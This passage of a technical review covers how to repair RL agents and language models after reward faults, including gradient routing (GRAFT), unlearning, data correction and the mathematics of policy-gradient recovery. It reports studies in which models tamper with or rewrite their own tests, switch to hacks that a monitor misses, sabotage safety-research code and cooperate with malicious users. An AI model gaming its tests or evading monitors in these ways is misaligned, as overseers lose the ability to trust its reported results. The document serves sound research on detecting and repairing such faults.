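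Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, set the strictest possible standard. After removing an episode, the agent's whole history of policies must have the same probability distribution as if a harmless dummy episode had taken its place from the start. Their agent stores how often it visited each pair, where it went next and the total reward, and plans from these totals before each episode. The removal works as follows:

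1. During learning, the agent arranges its episodes as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node holds the total for the episodes below it, plus random noise, and the agent plans only from the noisy totals.
2. To remove an episode, the algorithm substitutes the dummy's figures and moves up the tree, correcting each true total on the way.
3. At each node, it tests whether the old noisy total could equally have come from the corrected one. If so, it keeps the noisy total, and the plans that used it stand.
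4. If a test fails, it draws a new noisy total and reruns the learning that came afterwards.

More noise makes a rerun less likely but slows learning, and a setting ρ controls the trade-off. The chance of a rerun is ρ√(2 log₂ T) over T episodes, and the noise adds a term proportional to 1/ρ to the agent's regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that this added term is unavoidable. For a million one-step episodes with two actions and ρ = 0.01, the chance of a rerun is about 6%. But under their formula, with a 5% allowance for error, the agent disregards its records for an action until it has taken that action more than 100,000 times.

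This is practical for an occasional deletion but much less so for a fault that lasted a long time. If each deletion has a 6% chance of triggering a rerun, removing 100 episodes one after another would almost certainly trigger at least one, and a rerun may require knowing how later users would have responded to actions the agent never took. The method also works only with tables, and someone must build it into the agent before training. It does remove an episode's influence on everything that followed, which none of the offline methods attempts.

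Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied simulated robots that learn from several people's corrections, without reward. The people were simulated too, so the researchers could rerun the whole deployment without one of them and use the resulting robot as the target. When people corrected the robot by taking over the controls, repeating the other people's training sessions in their original order came as close to the target as random variation in training allowed. Retraining in one pass on the same corrections mixed together did not, because it lost their order.

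When people only nudged the robot, no method fully worked. With a nudge of 30% strength, the recorded action is still 70% the robot's own, and the removed person had helped to form the robot's behaviour. Even relabelling each correction with the person's true preference left the robot about as far from the target as before, because the removed person had also influenced which situations the others saw. An on-policy reinforcement learner has a similar problem, since correcting the rewards in its log does not supply the experience that a sound policy would have collected.

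Continuing to train without the person worked fairly well, with one exception. A habit of using a particular gap in a wall, which everyone else opposed, fell to 15% of its original strength and stayed there because the old corrections were still in the replay buffer. With those deleted, it fell to about 2%. More direct edits damaged performance. On a simulated arm, training the network to fit the unwanted corrections less closely lowered its success rate from 76% to 54%. Giving each person a separate add-on module and then deleting one person's module lowered the success rate to 2%, because the modules had learned to work together.

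### Training the fault into a removable module

That last failure is the problem that gradient routing has to solve. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, arrange in advance for a language model to learn its reward hacks in a part that engineers can later delete. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small modules to every layer, one to keep and one to discard. A monitor, which catches some kinds of hack and misses others, looks at every answer. At each training step:

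1. The model answers prompts with both modules switched on, and the faulty reward program scores the answers.
2. Answers that the monitor does not flag update both modules.
3. Answers that the monitor flags update only the module to discard, at double strength, so that the total pressure to learn from them stays about the same.
4. The model also practises in a separate environment, ideally one without hacks, with only the module to keep switched on. This teaches that module to work alone.

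After training, the engineers delete the other module.

The method also changes GRPO's baseline. Suppose four answers to one prompt are an honest success, an honest failure and two flagged hacks, with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1. The usual baseline is the average, 0.75, so the honest success gets only +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75. The module to be kept would then learn mostly what not to do. GRAFT averages only the unflagged answers, which gives a baseline of 0.5 and scores of +0.5 for the success and −0.5 for the failure.

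Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can tamper with its own test. The monitor caught every case where the model replaced the test with one that always passes, and nothing else.

| Training | Share of answers that hack |
|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Both modules, no routing, one deleted | about 22% |
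| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38%, counting only the flagged kind |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

The edited model could still solve problems without hacking. On a version of the task where hacking was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original. The deletion also removed hacks that had spread to other tasks. On a set of programming problems, the model hacked 40% of the time with both modules and 10% after the deletion, close to the original model's 11.5%.

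The comparison with penalties is the most useful part. Penalised models stopped replacing the test but instead removed the check that they had used each number once, a change the monitor could not detect. One of six toy tasks, run on a much smaller model, shows why. A correct answer to a question about colour earned a reward of 1.0, and adding "actually" or "indeed" earned another 0.1, but the monitor flagged only "actually". A penalty lowers the reward for using "actually", so using "indeed" earns the most. Filtering, which drops flagged answers from training, had much the same effect across the six tasks. GRAFT keeps the rewards for the two words equal, so the model has no incentive to favour the one the monitor misses.

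It is less clear why the unflagged hacks also disappear. In Countdown-Code, the model had already found a flagged hack that worked and had little to gain from finding others. In some of the toy tasks, however, the model produced unflagged hacks throughout training, and deletion still removed most of them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the module that is later deleted may already make such answers likely, or may absorb most of each update, but they have limited evidence for either explanation.

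A larger test used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples. Half the examples for Qwen3-32B contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When prompted to hack, the GRAFT model did so on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data did so on roughly 30%. Without that prompt, most methods produced models that hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear lead. Two methods produced models that hacked more, and one of these was filtering out only the labelled examples. Each result comes from a single training run.

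GRAFT can fail badly. In a toy arithmetic task, the edited model hacked about 60% of the time when the words the monitor caught were swapped with the words it missed. A model that produces only hacks has no honest answers to learn from. GRAFT often scored lower than penalties on the intended task, and in two toy tasks, omitting the practice with one module reduced performance almost to zero.

Of the methods here, this one best suits persisting corruption, since the reward stays wrong throughout training. It requires a monitor that recognises at least part of the bad behaviour. Engineers must also install it before the fault develops, because deleting the module won't remove a habit already present in the frozen model. Deletion doesn't correct the reward either, so further training on it without routing would probably teach the remaining module to hack.

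### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared removing bad examples from a training set, the obvious response, to replacing each bad answer with a good answer to the same prompt. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, not on-policy reinforcement learning, so there was no reward and the model's behaviour did not affect its training data.

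The fault was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. Of the model's coherent answers to a standard set of open questions, 28.5% were misaligned. In other runs, Epifano selected a random share of the bad examples and either deleted or corrected them before training, using the same examples for both treatments.

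| Share of bad examples treated | Misaligned answers after deleting them | Misaligned answers after correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each figure averages three training runs, too few to tell whether the difference at 10% is real. Correction also worked better than deletion on a second model and when the bad advice was financial instead of medical.

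Deleting half the bad examples therefore achieved almost nothing. Deletion worked for Khalifa and colleagues probably because they deleted every bad example, whereas those left in Epifano's data were enough to teach the fault.

Part of the benefit of correction comes from adding good answers. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, between the rates for deleting alone and correcting. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without changing the advice did not help, since the resulting rate of 29.6% is within the uncertainty of the original figure.

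Correction also worked on models that were already misaligned. Epifano trained the models with the 28.5% rate for another 107 steps, one pass through 1,712 examples. Corrected answers to the original prompts reduced the rate to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical prompts reduced it to 2.5%, so knowing the subject of the bad examples may be enough to repair a model without finding them. Ordinary conversations of similar length reduced the rate to 14.9%. The models trained on the corrected answers recovered only part of their medical skill, scoring about 75 out of 100 on held-out medical questions, compared with 85.5 for the original model.

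The result for reward hacking is weaker. Epifano trained a model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with ordinary examples, raising its score on a 100-point hacking scale from 20.9 to 63.5. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations before training made no difference. Correcting them lowered the score by 21.0 points, just short of the 21.3-point threshold for success that Epifano had set in advance. The model still hacked far more than the original. Epifano did not try to repair a model that had already learned to hack, which is the case that matters most here.

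Epifano did not test the medical repair under further training, so whether it lasts is also unknown. Resuming reinforcement learning with a faulty grader would be a much harder test than more fine-tuning on harmless data, because corrected examples change what the model tends to answer, but the grader would still reward any hack the model happened to try.

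## Does a corrected reward change the policy?

In the two-action example, an agent that keeps value estimates abandons the faulty action within seven or eight episodes of the correction. A policy-gradient agent can take thousands, even though every reward it receives is now correct, because it learns from the difference between each reward and its average reward. The faulty action now earns zero, so an agent that nearly always takes it has an average close to zero, and the difference is usually too small to change the policy much.

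Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe five steps by which reinforcement learning removes a bad behaviour. Training has to present inputs that could bring out the behaviour, the model has to sometimes do something else, doing something else has to change the reward, the reward has to change the policy, and the new policy has to carry over to other inputs. If any step fails, the behaviour survives. A step can fail because of ordinary flaws or because the model deliberately resists its training. When a policy-gradient agent has settled on a faulty action, the second step is the weak point, because the agent seldom does anything else.

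### Recovery time for two actions

A typical policy-gradient agent stores a number called a logit, θ, for each action. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to e^θ. For a task with one state, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average update as

dθ(a)/dt = π(a)[r(a) − r̄]

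where π(a) is the probability of action a and r̄ is the agent's average reward. Now let π stand for the probability of the honest action alone, and Δ for its reward minus the faulty action's. The honest action earns (1 − π)Δ more than the average and the faulty action earns πΔ less. The honest logit therefore rises at the rate π(1 − π)Δ, the faulty one falls at the same rate, and the gap g between them changes at

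dg/dt = 2π(1 − π)Δ

This rate is close to zero when π is close to zero, however large the difference in reward. If the odds against the honest action start at o to 1, the time to reach even odds is (o − 1/o + 2 ln o)/(2Δ). After the correction, Δ is 0.5, so the agent needs about 108 time units to reach even odds if the honest action starts with a probability of 1%, and about 1,013 if it starts at 0.1%. With a learning rate of 0.1, a time unit is ten updates. An agent that starts at 1% spends about half of the 108 time units getting to 2%.

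An imperfect patch hinders a policy-gradient agent more than a value-based one. If the faulty action still earns 0.4, a value-based agent prefers the honest action, but the policy-gradient agent takes five times as long because Δ is only 0.1. If the faulty action still earns 0.6, Δ is negative and the honest action keeps getting rarer.

Recovery also takes longer after a longer fault. The faulty action earned 0.5 more than the honest one during the fault and earns 0.5 less after the correction, so the agent takes as long to unlearn the fault as it took to learn it. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) proves a version of this for discrete updates, where an agent that has made n updates towards the wrong action needs more than n opposite ones to get back. It also shows that the delay compounds when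 one decision depends on another, and when the learning rate shrinks. In a value table with a constant step size, by contrast, the number of corrupted visits made no difference.

### Guaranteed recovery can still be slow

Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that an agent following the average update in a one-state task always reaches the best policy eventually. With a step size of 0.4, its loss after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action ever has. For c = 0.01, this bound doesn't fall below 0.5 until 100,000 updates, although the agent in the example would reach even odds after about 270. The bound is loose, but the starting policy does affect how long learning takes. An agent can give up a faulty action quickly and still spend a long time on a mediocre substitute. In one of their experiments, three actions earned 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent began with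 a 94% probability of taking the worst. When the best action started at 5% and the middle one at 1%, the agent was close to the best policy within 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, it moved to the middle action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

Mei and Osband (2026) explain why in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Suppose the agent now takes the middle action 94% of the time, the worst 5% and the best 1%. The worst action pulls the average reward down to 0.861, below the middle action's reward, so the middle action's logit is still rising, about 26 times as fast as the best action's. Their modified update gives less weight to rare actions that do worse than average, and in its limiting form it ignores all below-average actions. This removes the trap when each action has its own logit, though the guarantee can fail when actions share parameters.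 It would not help in the two-action example, where there is no third, worse action to lower the average. There the gap would grow at 2π(1 − π)²Δ, slightly slower than before.

Worst-case convergence is much slower in tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves that convergence can take exponential time even if the agent starts with equal action probabilities and follows the exact average update.

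Real agents must estimate the average update from the actions they sample. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the plain method still approaches the best policy, with an expected loss that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. Some methods that are much faster with exact updates, including natural policy gradient, can fail permanently with sampled ones. The form of natural policy gradient they analyse divides each reward by the probability of the action taken and adds the result to that action's logit. Suppose the faulty action is truly worth 0.1, the honest action's probability has fallen to 1%, and the step size is 1. Each time the agent takes the faulty action, that action's logit rises by about 0.1 and the honest action's probability falls by about a tenth. The agent therefore has only about a 10% chance of ever trying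 the honest action again, even though every reward is correct.

An out-of-date baseline can help an agent abandon a faulty action once its reward is corrected. In the ordinary sampled update, a baseline that is too high pushes the agent away from whichever action it takes, honest or faulty, and the two effects cancel on average. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, propose changing only the logit of the action taken, by the reward minus the baseline. Just after a correction, the faulty action earns 0, but the agent's baseline is still close to 1 because it was learned from corrupted rewards. If the honest action has a probability of 1%, the gap between the two logits initially closes about 100 times as fast as under the ordinary update. The advantage fades as the baseline adjusts. There is no such advantage if the fault made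 a good action look bad, because the baseline is then accurate for the mediocre action the agent has settled on, and only random noise in the rewards can move the agent away from that action.

### Groups in which every answer scores zero

GRPO has no stored baseline that could be out of date. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, calls an answer's score its normalised advantage. For answer i in a group of G answers, it is

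A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a model always exploits a faulty grader, every answer in the group scores 1, so every advantage is zero. After someone fixes the grader, every answer scores 0, and every advantage is still zero. The advantage formula divides zero by zero when all the scores are equal, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case. The reward on the training chart therefore drops from 1 to 0, but the rewards produce no update to the policy.

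For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that a group of G answers with k successes produces an update of length √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of 16, that is 0 for no successes, 0.24 for one and 0.5, the maximum, for eight. One honest success therefore produces almost half the largest possible update. But if the model attempts an honest answer 0.1% of the time, only 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, of groups contain an attempt. Only honest successes score 1, so if one attempt in ten succeeds, only about 0.16% of groups contain a success and produce an update.

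If the corruption persists, even a group containing both honest attempts and hacks can fail to steer the policy away from hacking. An honest success and a successful hack both score 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, and it makes honest failures less probable.

The problem extends beyond GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt's expected update is close to zero whenever the rewards for its answers barely vary, however bad the answers are, and that the same holds for PPO. Optimizers that rescale the whole update don't solve this, because prompts with more varied rewards still dominate the update. A fault confined to a few kinds of prompt could therefore persist while the model improves at everything else. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends recording the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, starting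 from the first training step, because other metrics may look normal after learning has stopped.

### Remedies for unanimous groups

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025). The system generates extra groups, discards those in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and continues until the batch is full. This keeps the updates from shrinking and becoming noisy, and DAPO reached the same performance sooner with it. But it doesn't make honest answers more common. If 0.1% of answers are honest, the model has to write about 1,000 answers, or 63 groups, to find one honest attempt, with or without the filter. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that dynamic sampling requires considerably more computation and doesn't guarantee better results. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that dynamic sampling makes poor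 use of the rare correct answers it finds, and proposes increasing those answers' advantages.

Clipping also limits how much the policy can learn from a rare success. PPO and GRPO reuse each batch for several updates, but they stop pushing an action's probability up once it has risen by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, an action that starts with a probability of 0.1% gets no further push from that batch once it passes 0.12%.

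Other methods try to learn from the unanimous groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several, including one that derives advantages from how uncertain the model was about each token. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for diversity, so that answers with equal accuracy can still receive different scores. Signals like these can move a model away from a hack, but they contain no information about which alternative is honest, so the model might find another hack. Discarding unanimous groups can also do harm. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), masking them made GRPO substantially worse when it reused each batch several times, because revisiting them had helped keep the policy close to where it was at the start of the batch. During a repair, that starting policy is the corrupted one, so it is unclear whether staying close to it would help.

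An entropy bonus rewards the agent for spreading probability over more actions. Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that this can greatly speed up convergence, although the agent converges to a slightly random policy unless someone later removes the bonus. In the two-action example, a bonus of weight τ changes the rate to 2π(1 − π)(Δ − τg). Since g is negative while the agent prefers the faulty action, the bonus adds to the push towards honesty. But the factor π(1 − π) remains, so a very rare action still recovers slowly. For a language model, much of the extra randomness may vary the wording of its answers rather than its approach.

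Training the agent directly on demonstrations of the honest action removes that factor. The gap then grows at a rate of 2(1 − π), which is fastest when the honest action is rare. The table gives the time to reach even odds.

| Training on the corrected reward | Honest action starts at 1% | Honest action starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient alone | 108 | 1,013 |
| With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1 | 65 | 471 |
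| Demonstrations of the honest action | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Laroche and Tachet des Combes achieve a similar speed without a demonstrator by training the policy towards the action with the highest estimated value. With a learning rate of 0.1, their bound implies that undoing 10,000 updates takes at most 78 new ones. The method requires the value estimates to have already recovered, and they list it as incompatible with updates from sampled actions.

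*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a system that keeps correct answers from earlier in training, which can serve as demonstrations. If every new answer in a group is wrong, the system replaces one with a stored correct answer to the same prompt. After a grading fault, an engineer would have to regrade the stored answers before reusing them.

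A copy of the model from before the corruption can also supply answers for training. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. It proves that the number of graded answers needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the chance that the model writing the answers gets one right. That model need not be the one being trained. If the clean copy is right 10% of the time and the corrupted one 0.1%, having the clean copy write the answers reduces the 1/α factor from 1,000 to 10. If neither has a realistic chance of being right, the number of graded answers needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Rewarding each correct step instead of only the final result avoids this.

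### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was when training began. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much two policies' probabilities differ. It normally helps preserve the model's existing abilities, but if a repair starts from the corrupted model, it helps preserve the fault. Brown and colleagues make the general point that a stronger penalty favours any behaviour present at the start.

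Under such a penalty with weight β, training can raise the odds of the honest action to at most e^(Δ/β) times its odds under the reference policy. This limit follows from the formula for the best policy under the penalty, and it holds however long training continues. The table shows the limits for Δ = 0.5.

| Penalty weight β | Ceiling if the honest action starts at 1% | Ceiling if it starts at 0.1% |
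|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 96% |

The ceiling has little effect at lower penalty weights. GRPO runs can use weights as low as 0.001, so the penalty is not always the reason a repair stalls.

An engineer who wants to keep a strong penalty can periodically replace the reference with the latest policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that these resets let a model reach the best policy in a series of small improvements. With β = 1, each round can multiply the odds of an honest answer by up to e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the penalty no longer sets a fixed limit on the total gain. Ten rounds are enough to raise the share of honest answers from 1% to 50%, and 14 are enough from 0.1%. The model still needs honest answers to learn from in each round, and the number of samples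 in their guarantee rises in proportion to how rare the best answers were at the start. If the reward is still wrong, resets also let the model move further toward the behavior it wrongly favors.

The penalty helps the repair if the reference is a clean earlier copy of the model. Suppose that copy gives the two actions equal probability and the corrupted model takes the honest one 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty then nearly doubles the initial rate of recovery. In DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO, the penalty is separate from the advantages, so it can pull the model towards the clean copy even when every answer in a group scores zero.

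Penalizing a model for moving away from a good starting model does not guarantee that training will preserve the starting model's strengths. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the model initially gives the best answer at least one time in six. Plain policy gradient then makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward rises, and needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A penalty weak enough to permit real improvement is too weak to prevent this.

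### Models that stopped hacking and started again

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed two small language models leave reward hacking and return to it. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, although the prompt never suggested it. Training went through three phases:

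1. For about the first ten steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but most of the attempts failed because the new tests contained checks that the model's own solution couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded.
3. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and hacking took over.

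The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. By the end of training, Phi hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained without that access.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned so little reward. They first tested this by switching to easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving them honestly and never relapsed, but Llama, which solved fewer, still relapsed. In a second test, they capped how many correct answers, out of the 256 answers the model wrote per step, could contribute to each update. As they lowered the cap from 50 to 10, the honest phase became shorter and successful hacking began earlier in both models. The cap is the stronger test because it changes how much reward honest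 solutions provide without changing the problems.

The loophole stayed open throughout, so the experiment is evidence about persisting corruption rather than a corrected reward. The models stopped hacking because their early hacks failed, and they resumed when they found one that worked. If Wu and Tang had closed the loophole during the honest phase, the later hacks would have earned nothing. The experiment shows that a model can look repaired for about 15 steps simply because its hacks are failing. It also suggests that starting with problems the model can solve could be an easy way to help repair after past corruption, because more of the model's honest attempts would earn a reward.

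### Getting the policy to move

For policy-gradient agents, this evidence counts against simply correcting the reward and continuing to train. That approach works while honest behaviour is reasonably common. If 10% of attempts are honest, about 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one, but if only 0.1% are honest, the model may learn almost nothing from a long and expensive run. The engineer can check which case applies before training by sampling some answers and grading them with the corrected reward.

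The case for direct editing, in the form of training on honest examples, strengthens the most. Training on Epifano's corrected answers repaired an already misaligned model in 107 steps, and the two-action calculation suggests why such examples can act quickly when good behaviour has become rare. Once they have made honest answers appear in most groups, the corrected reward can continue the repair. The case for rollback also strengthens, because a clean copy may still attempt honest answers often. Even if the engineer keeps the later model, the clean copy can serve as the reference policy or write the demonstrations.

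Whether exploration should be controlled first depends on whether the corruption has ended. If it has, the agent needs more exploration, and blocking the faulty action helps only if the agent learns from the honest action that replaces it, so that the block provides demonstrations. If the corruption persists, none of the faster methods repairs the policy permanently. For example, suppose demonstrations have raised the agent's probability of choosing the honest action to 50%. If the reward for the faulty action is still 0.5 higher, that probability will fall back to 1% after another 108 time units.

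## Does a correction spread beyond the visited pairs?

After the corrected reward has changed what the agent does in the faulty states, errors may remain wherever else the fault had spread. In a value table, the correction spreads back to earlier states given enough episodes. When values or policies share parameters, it may stop before reaching those states. In a language model, it can fix one kind of conversation and leave another unchanged.

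### A five-step corridor

Suppose a corridor has five states with one move in each, and only the last move earns a reward. A fault set that reward to 1 instead of 0, and the agent has learned inflated values for all five moves. In the first episode after an engineer corrects the reward, SARSA updates the first four moves before the agent reaches the end. Each of those updates uses the next move's old value as its target, so only the last move's value falls. The fourth move's value starts to fall in the second episode, and the first move's value in the fifth.

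That first change at the start is tiny. With α = 0.1, it removes a hundred-thousandth of the error.

| Move | First affected in episode | Half the error gone by episode | Nine-tenths gone by episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| Third | 3 | 27 | 52 |
| First | 5 | 47 | 78 |

In a table, this only delays the correction. SARSA's target uses the value of the pair that the agent visits next, so the agent always updates that pair one step later. The length of the delay depends heavily on the order of the updates. With a step size of 1, the correction takes five episodes to reach the start, but a single pass through the stored steps in reverse order would also get it there. If the last move still gives the wrong reward, the same chain of updates keeps the value at the start wrong, and would make it wrong again after a reset.

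### When two values share a parameter

Shared parameters can make an error grow even after the reward is corrected, as a variant of a textbook example shows. An agent stores a single number w, and values the earlier of two moves at w and the later one at 2w. Neither move now earns a reward, so w should be 0, but the fault has left it at 1. Each update to the later move lowers w by 4αw. Each update to the earlier move raises w by 0.8αw because, with γ = 0.9, its target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is higher than its current value of w. The error therefore shrinks if the agent updates both moves equally often, and grows if it updates the earlier one more than five times as often as the later one.

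In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) argue that agents routinely get this balance wrong when they learn from their own experience. They compared a one-step problem with a multi-step one that requires bootstrapping. They gave the learner every possible transition, so poor exploration could not explain any failure. In the one-step problem, the error fell at the states the agent visited most until learning was nearly complete. With bootstrapped targets, the error tended to grow at those states for long periods, whereas the argument for continuing to train depends on it falling there.

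Their illustration is a tree with seven states: a root, two middle states and four leaves. In each state the agent goes left or right, and a move from a leaf ends the episode with a reward. The agent passes through the root in every episode but reaches any particular leaf only in some, so most updates go to the upper states, whose targets come from leaf values that the agent has seldom corrected. The states also fall into two groups with shared parameters, so the resulting errors spread to other states in the same group, including ones whose values were already right. Updating the leaves first and the root last avoids nearly all of this, just as the reverse pass does in the corridor.

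### An exponential delay, and its limits

Kumar and colleagues also prove that the delay can be very long. They consider trees with H levels and about 2^H states, where the only reward is 1, for one move from one leaf. The features can represent the correct values almost perfectly. But when Q-learning weights its data by how often the current policy visits each pair, it needs on the order of γ^(−H) rounds of fitting to reach the correct values, if it reaches them at all. A replay buffer doesn't improve the bound.

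With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 levels, γ^(−H) is about 23,000. With 100 levels it is 2.7, so the bound is weak unless episodes are much longer than the roughly 100 steps such an agent looks ahead.

The theorem covers Q-learning with a policy that keeps changing, not SARSA-style evaluation of a fixed policy. For a fixed policy, textbook theory guarantees that on-policy updates converge if the values are weighted sums of features, although the limit can be somewhat wrong if the features can't represent the true values. The example with w suggests why these updates converge. An agent that follows one policy updates the later move every time the earlier one leads to it. Neither result covers a SARSA agent that also changes its policy. The theorem's proof also starts from values near zero, so it describes an agent learning about a reward it had never valued, which is closer to recovering from an underrated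 pair than from an overrated one.

The experiments are more worrying for repair than the theorem. On a 16-by-16 grid, with a network that could represent the correct values, an on-policy learner's error fell quickly but then settled well above zero, and the agent's performance never recovered. With a replay buffer this happened less often, but the error sometimes jumped even when the policy was almost optimal. Kumar and colleagues also cite a two-state example in which on-policy updates with shared parameters have two different fixed points. The final values can therefore depend on the initial ones, unlike in a table, so an agent that starts from corrupted values might settle on worse values than a new agent would. None of these experiments started from corrupted values, so this remains a conjecture.

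### Training less on unreliable targets

The remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose, DisCor, leaves the agent's exploration alone and changes how much each stored record counts. A second network estimates the accumulated error Δ of each value. It adds the latest gap between the value and its target to γ times the estimated error of the next pair. Each record then gets the weight

w(s,a) ∝ exp(−γΔ(s',a')/τ)

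where (s', a') is the pair whose value appears in the target, and τ is a running average of Δ. With γ = 0.9, a record whose target has an average error counts 0.41 times as much as one whose target is exact. If the error is three times the average, the record counts only 0.07 times as much. The last step of an episode always gets full weight because its target is a plain reward. Learning therefore tends to proceed from the end of the task backwards.

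DisCor improved the average success rate on six difficult robot-arm tasks by about 50% over ordinary SAC, according to Robohub's article. When one agent learned ten tasks at once, DisCor made progress on seven after 500,000 steps, and SAC on three. Neither method was clearly better on standard simulated robots, which SAC already handles well. A common alternative, giving more weight to the records with the largest errors, did badly when rewards were rare, probably because many of those errors came from wrong targets.

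DisCor could help once the corruption has stopped, though not immediately. Its error estimates are themselves bootstrapped, so they take several rounds to reflect that a correction at the last step has made earlier targets unreliable. If the corruption continues, DisCor would probably do harm because it treats every reward as correct. It would give a false reward on the last step full weight and spread the error to earlier states sooner.

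### From value tables to language models

GRPO does no bootstrapping, so neither the corridor's delay nor the theorem about trees applies to a language model trained with it. The model's parameters are still shared across prompts, so training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others. We cannot tell from results about value estimates whether that change repairs the other answers.

Faults do spread this way, as the goblins did at OpenAI. Khalifa and colleagues found that models trained on the arithmetic task with the faulty test also cheated more on ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41%. The most affected model had disabled the test on the arithmetic task, but on the programming problems models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code. The models seem to have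 learned a general tendency to cheat as well as a particular trick.

Correcting tampering on the arithmetic task also affected cheating on programming problems. The penalties left some cheating on one set of problems but reduced it from 14% to 3% on a harder set. The penalties never applied to copied answers, so this is good evidence that a correction can reduce a form of cheating it did not target, at least before the habit has fully formed.

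### Safety training that stops at chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), from Anthropic, describes the best-known attempt to repair a model after it had learned to hack its reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models several ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated settings, for instance by sabotaging code meant for safety research and cooperating with malicious users.

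The researchers then applied standard safety training on ordinary chat prompts, rewarding the answers people prefer. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it uses tools to take actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that training in one setting carries over to the other, and adds that the usual size of the gap is unknown.

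MacDiarmid and colleagues reported three remedies that worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable so that it does not learn to associate hacking with being a bad assistant. Of these, only the more varied safety training can repair a model that has already learned to hack.

It is unclear how general these findings are. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of open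 questions. Training on the documents alone made two of the models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. The results for inoculation prompting were also less clear. Golechha and colleagues did not test safety training as a repair, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding about chat and agentic tasks.

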